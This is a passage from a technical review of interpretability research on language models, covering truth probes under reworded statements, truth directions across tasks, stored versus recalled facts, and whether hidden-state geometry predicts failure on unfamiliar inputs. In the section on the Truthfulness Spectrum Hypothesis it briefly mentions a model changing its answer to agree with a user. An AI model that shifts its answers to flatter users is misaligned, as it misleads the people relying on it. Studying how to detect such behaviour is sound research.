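| Code | 30 | 0.82–0.89 | 1.17–1.23 | 0.77–0.82 |

The difference is highly significant for mathematics in all three models, significant for code in only one, and not significant for facts in any. Du argues that an impossible operation disrupts the usual structure of a mathematics question, whereas a question about Atlantis has the same form as any other question about a country.

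The result for facts is weak evidence that no signal exists, because with only ten pairs, an AUC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.12. The true AUC could be as high as the AUC for mathematics.

The AUCs for mathematics and code may also be too high. Du measures each prompt's distance from the centre of the answerable prompts. Because the answerable prompts determine that centre, they tend to be closer to it even if answerability makes no difference. If the 60 code prompts all pointed at right angles to one another, randomly labelling half of them "answerable" would still produce a gap of about 0.26 between the two groups' average distances. The actual gaps for code are between 0.29 and 0.41. Du's significance test allows for this bias by recomputing the centre every time it shuffles the labels, but the AUC doesn't. This probably explains why code can have high AUCs but mostly insignificant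 differences.

The signal for mathematics passes the significance test, but it may reflect wording more than answerability. One pair contrasts "What is 17 multiplied by 19?" with "What is 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter?" The second question has twice as many words and replaces a number with a phrase about astronomy, so averaging over all its tokens will move it away from a cluster of arithmetic questions. In all three models, 19 of the 50 unanswerable mathematics prompts were closer to the centre of the factual questions than to that of the mathematics questions.

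The results by layer support the suspicion that distance tracks unusual wording. In a test on 20 of the mathematics pairs, the gap was largest between layers 2 and 5 and mostly shrank after that. By those layers, the model has done little of the processing needed to detect that a question has no answer, but unusual words can easily affect its hidden states. Du acknowledges that the unanswerable prompts may simply contain unusual wording, and says the next step is to control for perplexity. A simple check would be to add answerable questions with similar phrases, such as "What is 17 multiplied by the number of legs on a spider?" If these were also far from the centre, distance would be tracking the wording.

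Whatever distance from the centre measures, it doesn't determine how a model behaves. Du read the answers of Llama and Qwen to 20 of the unanswerable mathematics questions, and each model invented an answer to 10 of them. The two questions furthest from the centre in both models were to find the next prime after the largest prime and the value of π for a square. Qwen correctly refused to answer both, but Llama made up answers.

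## Whether true and false statements stay separable

Unfamiliar inputs change a model's hidden states, but this matters only if the states lose information the model needs or the model can no longer use that information. Researchers can test for lost information by rewording statements and checking whether a probe of the hidden states can still distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show one way a network trained to predict text can come to separate true statements from false ones. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so knowing whether an earlier statement was true helps to predict the next. The network first memorised individual facts and only later separated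 true from false along a single direction. In this toy setting, at least, the separation comes from the training data.

### New probes for altered statements

Haller and colleagues tested ten open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. One of these, True-False, contains simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA) are sets of exam-style questions, which the team turned into statements by joining each question to one of its possible answers.

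The researchers then altered the statements by making one to five random character edits, inserting stray punctuation, negating them, putting them into Yoda's word order, or machine-translating them into French and Spanish. For each version of a dataset, they trained one linear probe and one small neural network on the hidden state of each statement's last token. A third method, P(True), uses no probe. Its prompt contains six worked examples and a question about whether the statement is correct, and the method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible replies.

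Most earlier studies trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another. Haller and colleagues instead trained and tested a new probe on each altered version. The two designs can give opposite results. Suppose true statements lie to the right of false ones, but negation reverses the order. A probe trained on the original statements would get every negated statement wrong, while a new probe trained on negated statements would separate them perfectly. The failure of a new probe is therefore stronger evidence than a failure to transfer that the hidden states themselves have become harder to separate.

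Haller and colleagues checked perplexity, their stand-in for unfamiliarity, against Dolma, the open training corpus of the OLMo models. For each version of True-False, they averaged how often its six-token sequences occur in Dolma and took the logarithm. Across 12 versions, this number correlated at −0.69 with OLMo 7B's perplexity. Perplexity therefore tends to rise as wording gets rarer, but the counts account for only about half of its variation, and with 12 points the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to −0.9. When the team used the counts in place of perplexity, separability still fell as wording got rarer.

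### How fast separability falls

On the unaltered True-False statements, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B, but AUC fell as perplexity rose. To summarise each decline, Haller and colleagues fit a straight line to AUC against average perplexity, with one point for each version of the dataset. The table gives the slopes on True-False for five of the models.

| Model | Small neural network | Linear probe | P(True) |
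|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.84 | −0.54 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

By this measure, Llama 70B is the least robust model and Gemma 3 4B the most robust. Llama 8B declined fastest on MMLU, where the slope for the small neural network was −1.76. The slope was −0.77 on OpenBookQA and less than 0.5 in magnitude on the other two datasets.

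The paper calls these slopes standardised, which normally means that both variables are divided by their standard deviations. With a single predictor, such a slope equals the correlation, so it can't be below −1. But Llama 70B's slope is −1.53 here and −5.30 on MMLU. The slopes may be percentage points of AUC per unit of perplexity, though the paper gives no unit.

If so, comparisons between models are unreliable. Suppose two models each lose 20 points of AUC, one as its perplexity rises from 20 to 60 and the other as it rises from 20 to 220. Their slopes are −0.5 and −0.1, so the second looks five times as robust despite the same loss. This effect could also exaggerate the decline on MMLU. Three of the 11 topics in that comparison are history subjects with long passages, where a few typos barely change the average perplexity, so even a small loss of AUC produces a steep slope. Gemma's flat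 slopes are ambiguous too, since a slope of zero can mean that a probe always separated the statements or that it never did.

Comparisons within one model are more reliable because all three methods share the same perplexities. For Llama 70B, P(True) declines about a quarter as fast as the small neural network probe, so the model can apparently still judge many altered statements that the probe no longer separates. P(True) gives the model a question and six examples, so the model processes the statement further, and *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that added context generally widens the separation between true and false. The hidden state at the end of a bare statement therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what the model can work out.

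### Translation, negation and questions answered correctly

Translation reduced AUC sharply without measurably raising perplexity. This appears to contradict the idea that separability declines because statements become unfamiliar, but perplexity may understate how unfamiliar a translated statement is. Perplexity is an average over tokens, and models often split foreign words into more tokens than English ones. If an English word is one token with a probability of 1/16, its perplexity is 16. If its French equivalent is two tokens, the first with a probability of 1/16 and the second almost certain, its perplexity is about 4.

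Negation changed neither perplexity nor the probes' AUC. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models represent truth robustly under negation, and that earlier probes failed on negated statements because of how they were trained. This conclusion may be too strong, because when every statement in the dataset contains "not", a new probe trained on it can ignore the word. It only has to learn whether the city and the country match, and classify the statement as false if they do. P(True) can't use this shortcut, and its AUC fell.

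The team repeated the MMLU analysis on questions that Llama 8B had answered correctly. True and false answers were easier to separate, but separability fell at least as fast, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions. So rewording makes true and false answers harder to separate even when the model gets the original question right. But Llama answered only the original questions, so the analysis doesn't show whether it fails on the same altered questions whose hidden states no longer separate. We would need to know that to connect lost separability to wrong answers.

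### Do typos remove information?

A typo can make a statement less informative as well as less familiar. Changing one letter turns "Tehran is in Iran" into "Tehran is in Iraq", which is false but keeps its "true" label in the dataset. More often, random edits produce a garbled name that could stand for several places. No probe could recover the original label in either case, however well the model represents facts.

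Lost information can't explain the whole decline, because two of the other alterations remove very little. Putting a statement in Yoda's word order keeps its words, and adding stray punctuation keeps every letter, yet both reduced AUC roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity, as typos did.

Models can also repair some typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) compared 100 cases in which Gemma 2 models predicted the right word despite a typo with 100 in which they didn't. When the models predicted the right word, more of the neurons that respond to typos were active between about 20% and 40% of the way through the network. The separability of true and false statements may therefore fall partly because this repair fails. A useful control would be to measure the decline again using only the misspelt statements that people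 restore correctly.

### Whether one truth direction works everywhere

Marks and Tegmark argued in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that models separate true statements from false ones along a direction in their representations that carries over between datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording alone could explain the results. A classifier given only word sequences did little better than chance on most of the datasets, and it transferred between datasets less well than the probes trained on the models' representations.

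In one exception, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another and tested it on statements that one number is smaller. It was right 7% of the time for Llama 2 13B and 55% for the 70B model. The 13B model's probe had apparently learned to detect when the first number was larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true but a "smaller than" statement false.

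Azizian and colleagues argued the opposite in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). However, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi point out in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) that Marks and Tegmark studied the truth of statements given to a model, while Azizian and colleagues studied the correctness of the model's own answers.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) also found directions nearly at right angles. To find each direction, they averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers over 50 questions. In two small models, the cosines between the directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were below 0.15 in absolute value. The science direction helped pick correct answers in related subjects but not on questions about misconceptions.

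A small cosine doesn't prove that two probes have nothing in common, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

The probes a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the data have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the cosine weighted by these variances is 91/109, or about 0.83, and the probes' outputs mostly agree.

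Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logical truths and facts within fiction. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they were barely better than chance at detecting when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. The model therefore has both general and specialised truth directions, and a probe trained on one dataset may find a mixture of them.

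The weighted cosine almost perfectly predicted how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). This explains less than it seems to, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between that probe's scores on the test data and the scores of a probe trained on that kind of data. The second probe is nearly always right, so any probe whose scores correlate with its scores must also do well.

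Intervening on the model's hidden states gave more evidence about causes. Pushing them along specialised directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing them along the general direction slightly worsened its performance. So the general direction may be a marker of truth that the model hardly uses when it answers.

Separability also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, these probes classified negated statements almost exactly backwards, but by the middle layers they classified them well. For arithmetic and for counting over longer lists, true and false statements became separable only in later layers. Haller and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the original wording and used it for every altered version. If the model needs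 a few more layers to process odd wording, true and false versions may still be separable in a later layer than the one they tested.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) reply directly to that work in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They had a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions as a patient, a clinician taking notes, or someone chatting online might phrase them. The clinical notes and the chatty versions had six to seven times the perplexity of the originals. Probes trained on textbook wording lost an average of 0.095 AUC on the three new styles. Mishra and colleagues call this loss modest, but the starting AUC was only 0.775, so the probes lost about a third of their advantage over guessing. Training on all four styles recovered 0.061 of the lost AUC, which suggests that most of the loss came from the probe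 rather than the hidden states.

Changing the source of the questions lowered the same probes' scores more, by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and by 0.21 on questions from an Indian entrance exam. Rewriting the Indian questions in the style of the originals made no difference. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the drop on the exam comes from how its wrong answers were written.

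### When the model misreads its own states

A probe may classify a claim correctly even when the model does not. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 1,500 claims in eight languages and asked for a verdict on each. They also trained probes for each language. The table gives average AUCs.

| | English | Seven other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.935 | 0.910 |
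| Model's own verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 |
| Verdict after correction | 0.870 | 0.859 |

The probes did almost as well in other languages as in English, so translation doesn't always destroy separability. Ahmad and colleagues searched for the best layer in each language and used a prompt that asked for a verdict. Either choice could explain why they found a much smaller loss of separability than Haller and colleagues did. The gap between a model's own verdicts and a probe on its hidden states was largest for Llama 3.2 3B in Arabic, where the verdicts scored 0.523, close to guessing, and the probe scored 0.871.

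Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the information was there but encoded along a direction that the rest of the network didn't use. For example, true and false English claims might differ along the first coordinate, and true and false Arabic claims along the second. If the output depended only on the first coordinate, it wouldn't reflect whether an Arabic claim was true, although a probe could still separate the true claims from the false ones. Rotating the Arabic states by 90 degrees would fix this.

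The correction shifts and rotates the hidden states for each language, at up to three layers, to match those for the same claims in English. It closed 75% of the gap on average and raised Llama's AUC in Arabic to 0.841. Random rotations of a similar size made the verdicts much worse.

This is unusually good evidence that geometry affects errors. A shift and a rotation preserve every distance between hidden states, so they can't add information about whether a claim is true. The verdicts improved because later layers could make better use of information that was already there. But the geometry may itself result from something else, such as the smaller amount of training text in most other languages, and Ahmad and colleagues don't know what rotates the states. The correction also fails sometimes, as with DeepSeek 67B in Arabic, where AUC rose only from 0.642 to 0.658.

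### Stored facts that models can't recall

Similarly, a model may fail to answer a factual question because it never stored the fact or because it can't retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested for both causes on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' answers, not probes.

They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the text. They count a fact as known if the model correctly answers four questions without that text. Two ask for the fact in its original direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two in reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

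GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Such models failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without extra reasoning, and 11% or 12% with it. On this account, most errors occur because models fail to recall facts they have encoded, rather than because they never encoded them.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four of the others. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, 99% of facts would count as encoded but only 66% as known, even though no test was harder than any other. Real successes aren't independent, so this calculation overstates the effect, but the headline figures alone don't show that recall is the main problem.

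Other results are better evidence that models can store facts they fail to recall. Most models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list, so they must have stored some link in both directions. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. If models lacked both kinds of fact, we would expect reasoning to help about equally little with each.

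Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing, but both of their phrasings were ordinary English. Their results show that models can handle a normal paraphrase. They did not test odd wording, such as Yoda's word order or a sentence full of stray commas, so their results don't conflict with the decline under such wording.

Failed recall may also explain why probes stop working on altered statements. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) found that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether its output is true. False answers based on a familiar but misleading association had hidden states much like those of correct answers. If truth probes depend on the same signal, a typo in a city's name could stop the model from recalling which country the city is in. The probe could then no longer separate true statements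 from false ones, even though the fact was still in the weights. We could test this by training a new probe on the model's hidden states after it has restored the original wording or reasoned about the altered statement. If the new probe could separate true from false statements, that would suggest the altered wording had only blocked recall.

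## Comparisons across many trained models

If geometry helps to cause failures on unfamiliar inputs, a model's hidden states on familiar inputs may show how badly it will fail on unfamiliar ones. Testing this requires many trained models that differ both in geometry and in how they fail. Two studies from 2026 made such comparisons and reached opposite conclusions. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues) found that geometry predicts failure in image classifiers. Kulkarni and colleagues found that it predicts almost nothing in small language models once they accounted for how each model was trained.

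### Class manifolds

An image classifier turns each picture into a vector, and its last layer separates the vectors of different classes with flat boundaries. The vectors for all pictures of one class, such as "dog", form a cloud called a class manifold.

To measure how easily the clouds separate, we can project them at random into a space with fewer dimensions. Clouds that are far apart and compact will usually stay separable even in a small space. Chou and colleagues define N_crit as the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary still separates the clouds at least half the time, so a lower N_crit means easier separation. It has the formula

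N_crit = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + R⁻²)).

P is the number of classes. D, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions along which each cloud varies. R, the effective radius, is the spread of a cloud relative to the length of the vector to its centre. Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1 and is low if the network has compressed the clouds without making them easier to separate. D, R and Ψ all give more weight to the points that matter most for placing the boundary.

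With P = 2, D = 10, Ψ = 0.8 and R = 1, N_crit is 20/1.6 = 12.5. Halving D lowers it to 6.25, and halving R instead lowers it to 5.

Lower-dimensional clouds (lower D) therefore make the training classes easier to separate. But among classifiers that did about equally well on those classes, the ones with lower D did worse on new classes. Lower Ψ was also associated with worse results on new classes, which is less surprising because lower Ψ makes separation harder in the formula.

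A network that only has to tell dogs from trucks doesn't need to record the shape of a dog's ears. If it discards this information, its vectors for dogs vary along fewer directions and are easier to separate from its vectors for trucks. But anyone who later uses the network's vectors to tell wolves from foxes will lack the information about ear shape. Chou and colleagues call such features overspecialised.

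Higher dimension goes with better transfer only among networks that have learned the training task about equally well. An untrained network has clouds of very high dimension but transfers badly, because little of that variation is useful.

### The same training classes, different transfer

Chou and colleagues trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For each kind of network and each of two optimisers, they trained 48 networks, one for every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. Every network correctly classified over 99% of its training pictures and between 88% and 95% of the test pictures.

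They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its vectors for CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. This classifier's accuracy measures how well the network's features transfer.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the sparsity of the vectors were weak and inconsistent predictors of transfer. D and Ψ predicted transfer well for every kind of network, as did the participation ratio, a simpler measure of how many directions each class varies along. The results were similar when the new classes came from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and when the team measured the geometry on the training pictures.

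The result was different when Chou and colleagues added noise, fog or other distortions to the CIFAR-10 test pictures. The classes stayed the same, so the original classifier could still be used. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though it was not reliable for every kind of distortion.

In an earlier experiment, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, varied how strongly a network learns new features, using a scale factor that makes the earlier layers learn faster relative to the final one. As they raised it, accuracy kept improving on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but accuracy on the new classes of CIFAR-100 improved at first and then fell sharply. Choosing networks by their accuracy on the original ten classes, even on corrupted images, would therefore have selected ones that transferred badly.

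### Older and newer weights for the same network

In a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues took 20 published architectures, each with two sets of weights trained on ImageNet. The newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy. The team predicted that the set with higher D and Ψ would transfer better, and made no prediction if the differences were too small or the two measures disagreed. They then trained linear classifiers for nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

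RegNet_X 1.6GF, a convolutional network, is one of the clearest cases. Its newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered D from 11.35 to 9.19. Accuracy on aircraft fell from 40.4% to 23.0%, and on cars from 54.0% to 40.5%.

The paper's results table lists predictions for 14 architectures on nine datasets, which makes 126 comparisons. The geometric prediction was right in 92 of them (73%). Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. That figure apparently covers all 20 architectures, since it matches 67 out of 180, but the rule does no better on the 126 comparisons alone.

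Always choosing the older weights would have worked nearly as well as using geometry. It would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), seven fewer than the geometric prediction. The two methods differ on only one of the 14 architectures, a Wide ResNet, for which the geometric prediction correctly favoured the newer weights.

So this test mostly shows that the newer training methods both compressed the clouds and harmed transfer, not that the compression caused the harm. The result also depends heavily on one family of networks, since eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets. The predictions were right in only 12 of 27 comparisons for the three vision transformers, which are the closest relatives of language models in the test.

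The test also does not favour the quantities in the formula over other geometric measures, which scored between 62% and 76% alone or in pairs. When Chou and colleagues retrained whole networks on flowers or cars, instead of just a linear classifier, networks starting from the older and newer weights reached similar final accuracy, though those with the older weights sometimes learned faster at first.

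### 108 small language models

Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 language models on 8 to 128 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The team varied the batch size (how many text sequences the model processes before each update), the weight decay, the learning rate and how far the learning rate falls by the end of training. To test the models out of distribution, they measured the loss on programming code from another corpus.

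The table shows the Spearman correlation between this loss and effective rank, for the final hidden states and for the unembedding matrix. Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the models, not on the size of the differences between them.

| What Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for | Final hidden states | Unembedding matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | −0.67 |
| Linear effect of model size and number of training tokens | 0.002 | −0.04 |
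| A scaling law fitted to size and tokens | 0.80 | −0.69 |
| All the training settings | 0.12 | −0.13 |

In the raw correlations, a higher effective rank of the unembedding matrix was associated with lower loss, but a higher effective rank of the hidden states was associated with higher loss. The effective rank of the hidden states varied little between models, but small, consistent differences between model sizes can still produce a high Spearman correlation, which may explain the 0.83.

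The correlations in the third row hardly changed, which is puzzling. A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow, so subtracting its predictions should remove the effect of size at least as well as subtracting a straight-line fit does. Perhaps the fitted law left much of the effect of size in place. Under the strictest control, in the last row, little of the relationship remains, as in the second row.

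Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether adding geometric measures improves predictions of OOD loss based on model size, computing power and training tokens. Isotropy, a measure of how evenly the rows of the unembedding matrix spread across directions, raised the share of variance explained the most, by 0.02. Adding effective rank made predictions for held-out models slightly worse.

The loss on familiar text predicted the OOD loss much better. Across the 108 models, the two losses lay close to a straight line.

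### How training settings move geometry and loss together

Larger batches raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, especially in the smaller models. Kulkarni and colleagues think this is because common tokens dominate the updates from small batches and push the matrix's rows in similar directions. But loss fell and then rose as batches grew. With a fixed 8 billion training tokens, a model with a batch size of 512 gets a sixteenth as many updates as one with a batch size of 32, so it may not have finished learning. The models with high effective rank and high loss were mostly those trained on few tokens with large batches.

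Stronger weight decay also raised effective rank at every model size, but the smallest models performed best with the weakest decay. Larger models did better with somewhat more. Keeping the final learning rate at 10% of its peak, rather than lowering it almost to zero, raised effective rank and loss.

The effect of the number of training tokens is harder to interpret. Models trained on more tokens had a higher effective rank and a lower loss, but Kulkarni and colleagues also used larger batches for these models. The higher rank may therefore come from the larger batches, and the lower loss from the extra text.

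Batch size and weight decay are confounders if they affect geometry and performance through separate paths. They can then make the two correlate even if neither influences the other. Kulkarni and colleagues favour this explanation and describe high effective rank as a by-product of good settings.

The weak correlations in the last row of the table, which control for training settings, are evidence against geometry as an independent cause, but much weaker evidence against geometry as a mediator. Suppose larger batches lowered the loss only by raising effective rank. Models trained with the same batch size would then have about the same rank and the same loss, so after controlling for batch size, rank would no longer predict loss. The experiments in which rank and loss rose together are better evidence against mediation, though the settings used in them may also have harmed the model in other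 ways that outweighed a benefit from higher rank.

The relationship may also be stronger in larger models. Within each of the six model sizes, effective rank correlated with loss at between −0.61 and −0.71. Controlling for the settings reduced this to almost nothing in the two smallest sizes, but a significant −0.48 remained at 75 million parameters. With only 18 models of each size and several variables to control for, this pattern could be chance. Kulkarni and colleagues also suspect that their small models were more often trained with batches larger than the best size, which would weaken the correlation in those models.

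Effective rank did help identify models that failed after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Some of the 4-million-parameter models had a low loss despite a very low effective rank, but became much worse after quantisation. This failure came from changed weights rather than unfamiliar text, but it shows that a model with a low loss can still have a fragile geometry.

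### Why the two studies disagree

The difference between images and text is probably not the main reason. When Chou and colleagues tested image classifiers on distorted pictures of the same classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, much as ordinary loss was for the language models.

The task used in the test seems to matter more. A classifier for new classes needs distinctions that the original training may never have rewarded, and accuracy on the old classes doesn't measure whether the network kept them. The language models still had to predict the next token, using the same unembedding matrix. Their loss on familiar text already includes any effect geometry has on that task, so measuring the geometry separately adds little.

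The code test may not have been very unfamiliar, because the Pile includes a large amount of code from GitHub, so all 108 models had been trained on some code. The result is good evidence about the effect of a change in the mixture of text, but weak evidence about inputs that are absent from the training data.

Kulkarni and colleagues also trained their models further on Python code, a setup closer to the transfer tests on images. After this training, a model's original loss no longer reliably predicted how well it did. The effective rank of the hidden states added 0.07 to the share of variance explained, more than any measure added in the OOD test. It added only 0.03 when the further training used mathematical web pages. These gains are small, but they fit the idea that geometry becomes more informative when the task changes.

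Chou and colleagues compared networks with nearly equal accuracy on familiar pictures, so accuracy couldn't explain the large differences in transfer. The language models, however, differed greatly in general ability, and differences that large can easily hide a smaller effect of geometry. In one comparison, a 4-million-parameter model had a loss of 6.68 on familiar text (a perplexity of about 800), while a 75-million-parameter model had a loss of 4.62 (a perplexity of about 100).

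The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement. Unlike D and Ψ, the participation ratio ignores how the classes separate, yet it also predicted transfer well, so the explanation is not that D and Ψ take the task into account. However, Chou and colleagues compute the participation ratio within each class, whereas effective rank describes all the hidden states or the whole unembedding matrix at once. Language models have a natural equivalent of classes, since we can group contexts by the token that follows them. Measuring the dimension of each group would allow a closer comparison with Chou and colleagues' results.

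Finally, the language models were tiny. Models with perplexities this high can't do the two-hop questions or altered arithmetic on which larger models fail, so testing them can't show whether geometry predicts those failures. A better test would compare larger language models that have nearly the same loss on familiar text but different training settings, using tasks that require something new.

### Spread in larger language models

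In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They define dispersion as the average cosine distance between the hidden states of different texts. For each model, they grouped 100,000 passages by perplexity and found that the final hidden states were more dispersed in groups with lower perplexity.

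Kulkarni and colleagues measured almost the same thing across their models, since average cosine similarity is 1 minus dispersion. The correlation between average cosine similarity and OOD loss was only 0.13, and −0.03 after they controlled for the training settings. The two results are compatible, because hidden states within one model may crowd together on difficult text even if a model whose states are more crowded overall is no worse than another. The first result also comes from groups of passages, so it probably overstates how well dispersion predicts the difficulty of a single passage.

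To compare models, Li and colleagues looked at the rows of the unembedding matrix for a set of important tokens, such as digits for mathematics. Their score is

G = (average distance among the digits) + (average distance between digits and everyday words).

This score ranked nine versions of Qwen in the same order as their accuracy on a mathematics test. But the versions differ in size and in how much mathematical training they received, and Li and colleagues didn't control for either, so the score may just reflect those differences. The score also rose with performance over the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, but so would almost anything that changes steadily during training.

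Their last experiment is more informative about causes because it deliberately changes the geometry. They trained GPT-2 small with an extra loss term that pushes hidden states apart. On Wikipedia text, with the learning rate that worked best, the extra term lowered perplexity after 1,000 steps only from 83.0 to 82.0. When they trained on both Wikipedia and Python code and pushed the two kinds of text apart, perplexity fell from 166.9 to 155.2 on Wikipedia and from 22.1 to 20.5 on code.

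Spreading the states apart can therefore help a model early in training, with the data and architecture unchanged. The spreading may only have made the model learn faster, since 1,000 steps is a very short run. The test texts also came from the same sources as the training texts, so the experiment doesn't show that spreading the states apart prevents failures on unfamiliar inputs.

### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

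In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict out-of-distribution behaviour from attention rather than from the arrangement of hidden states. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same answer on every training string. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The rules give different answers for "())(", which has two brackets of each kind, but whose third bracket closes one that was never opened.

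All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they differed widely on strings like this one. Some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A small third group apparently checked only whether the first bracket was an opening one, a shortcut they didn't use on familiar strings.

On familiar strings, some attention heads distinguished positions by whether the string up to that point had more closing brackets than opening ones. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. This pattern held separately for two-layer and three-layer models, and knowing whether a model had such a head improved predictions even after accounting for the training settings. Effective rank had largely failed that kind of test in the language models.

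However, the heads were not necessarily the cause. When the team replaced each model's attention with an equal weighting of all earlier tokens, models with one type of head got worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected if the head helped them. But models with the other, much more common type got better at applying it. The more common head was a sign that a model had learned the rule, even though the head interfered with applying it.

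A similar pattern appeared in 79 small language models that learned to turn English statements into questions. For "The dog that can bark will sleep", the correct question moves "will" to the front, but a model that always moves the first auxiliary verb would move "can". The training sentences fit both rules. Models with an attention head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary usually generalised correctly, but disabling those heads had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

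These models are very small, and the researchers knew in advance which two rules to look for. In a large language model, we rarely know which rules fit the training data. Still, as with image classifiers, measurements of the models' internals helped predict their behaviour when they performed almost equally well on familiar inputs and the new test required something that training had left open.

### One failure can fit several geometries

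A geometric measure that predicts failure may not identify what went wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that the same pattern of failure can be consistent with either a rank collapse, where hidden states vary along fewer directions, or a shift, where the hidden states move together to another part of the space.

For example, suppose a model represents two classes at −1 and +1 on a line and separates them at 0. If both classes shift up by 3 on unfamiliar inputs, they lie at 2 and 4, and the model assigns every input to the upper class. It does the same if both classes collapse to 0.5. With equal numbers of each class, accuracy is 50% in both cases.

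Retraining the classifier distinguishes a shift from a collapse. After a shift, a new boundary at 3 separates the classes perfectly, but after a collapse no boundary can. Chou and colleagues trained a new classifier for each new dataset, so a simple shift can't explain the poor transfer they found. Kulkarni and colleagues kept each model's unembedding matrix unchanged for the code test, so either a shift or a collapse could have caused the errors.

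The 2025 experiment on strong feature learning shows that this problem arises in real networks. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 both lost accuracy on new classes when they learned features too strongly. In VGG-11, the clouds for the new classes became wider relative to their centres, while in ResNet-18 they varied along more directions. Each change therefore explains the failure in only one of the two networks.

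## Controlled experiments on combining known facts

Comparing trained models can show which measurements correlate with failure, but rarely what causes it. Researchers can get closer to causes by writing the training data themselves, so they know exactly what a model has seen, or by editing a hidden state and observing how the answer changes. They have used both methods on the task of combining two known facts.

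Suppose a model can state that Ada's mother is Berta and that Berta was born in Cork. We then ask it where Ada's mother was born, and it has to answer without writing out any steps. The question doesn't name Berta, but the answer depends on her, so researchers call her the bridge entity. Models often fail such two-hop questions even when they can state both facts, though Queen and Zou found that newer models do better.

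### Patching and ablation

Patching means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Suppose Dora's mother is Edith, who was born in Oslo. A researcher runs the model on the question about Dora and saves the hidden state at the word "mother" in one layer. She then runs the model on the question about Ada, replaces the state at the same word and layer with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run. If the answer changes from Cork to Oslo, the state identifies the mother and later layers use it. If the answer changes to something unrelated, the patch may just have disrupted the computation.

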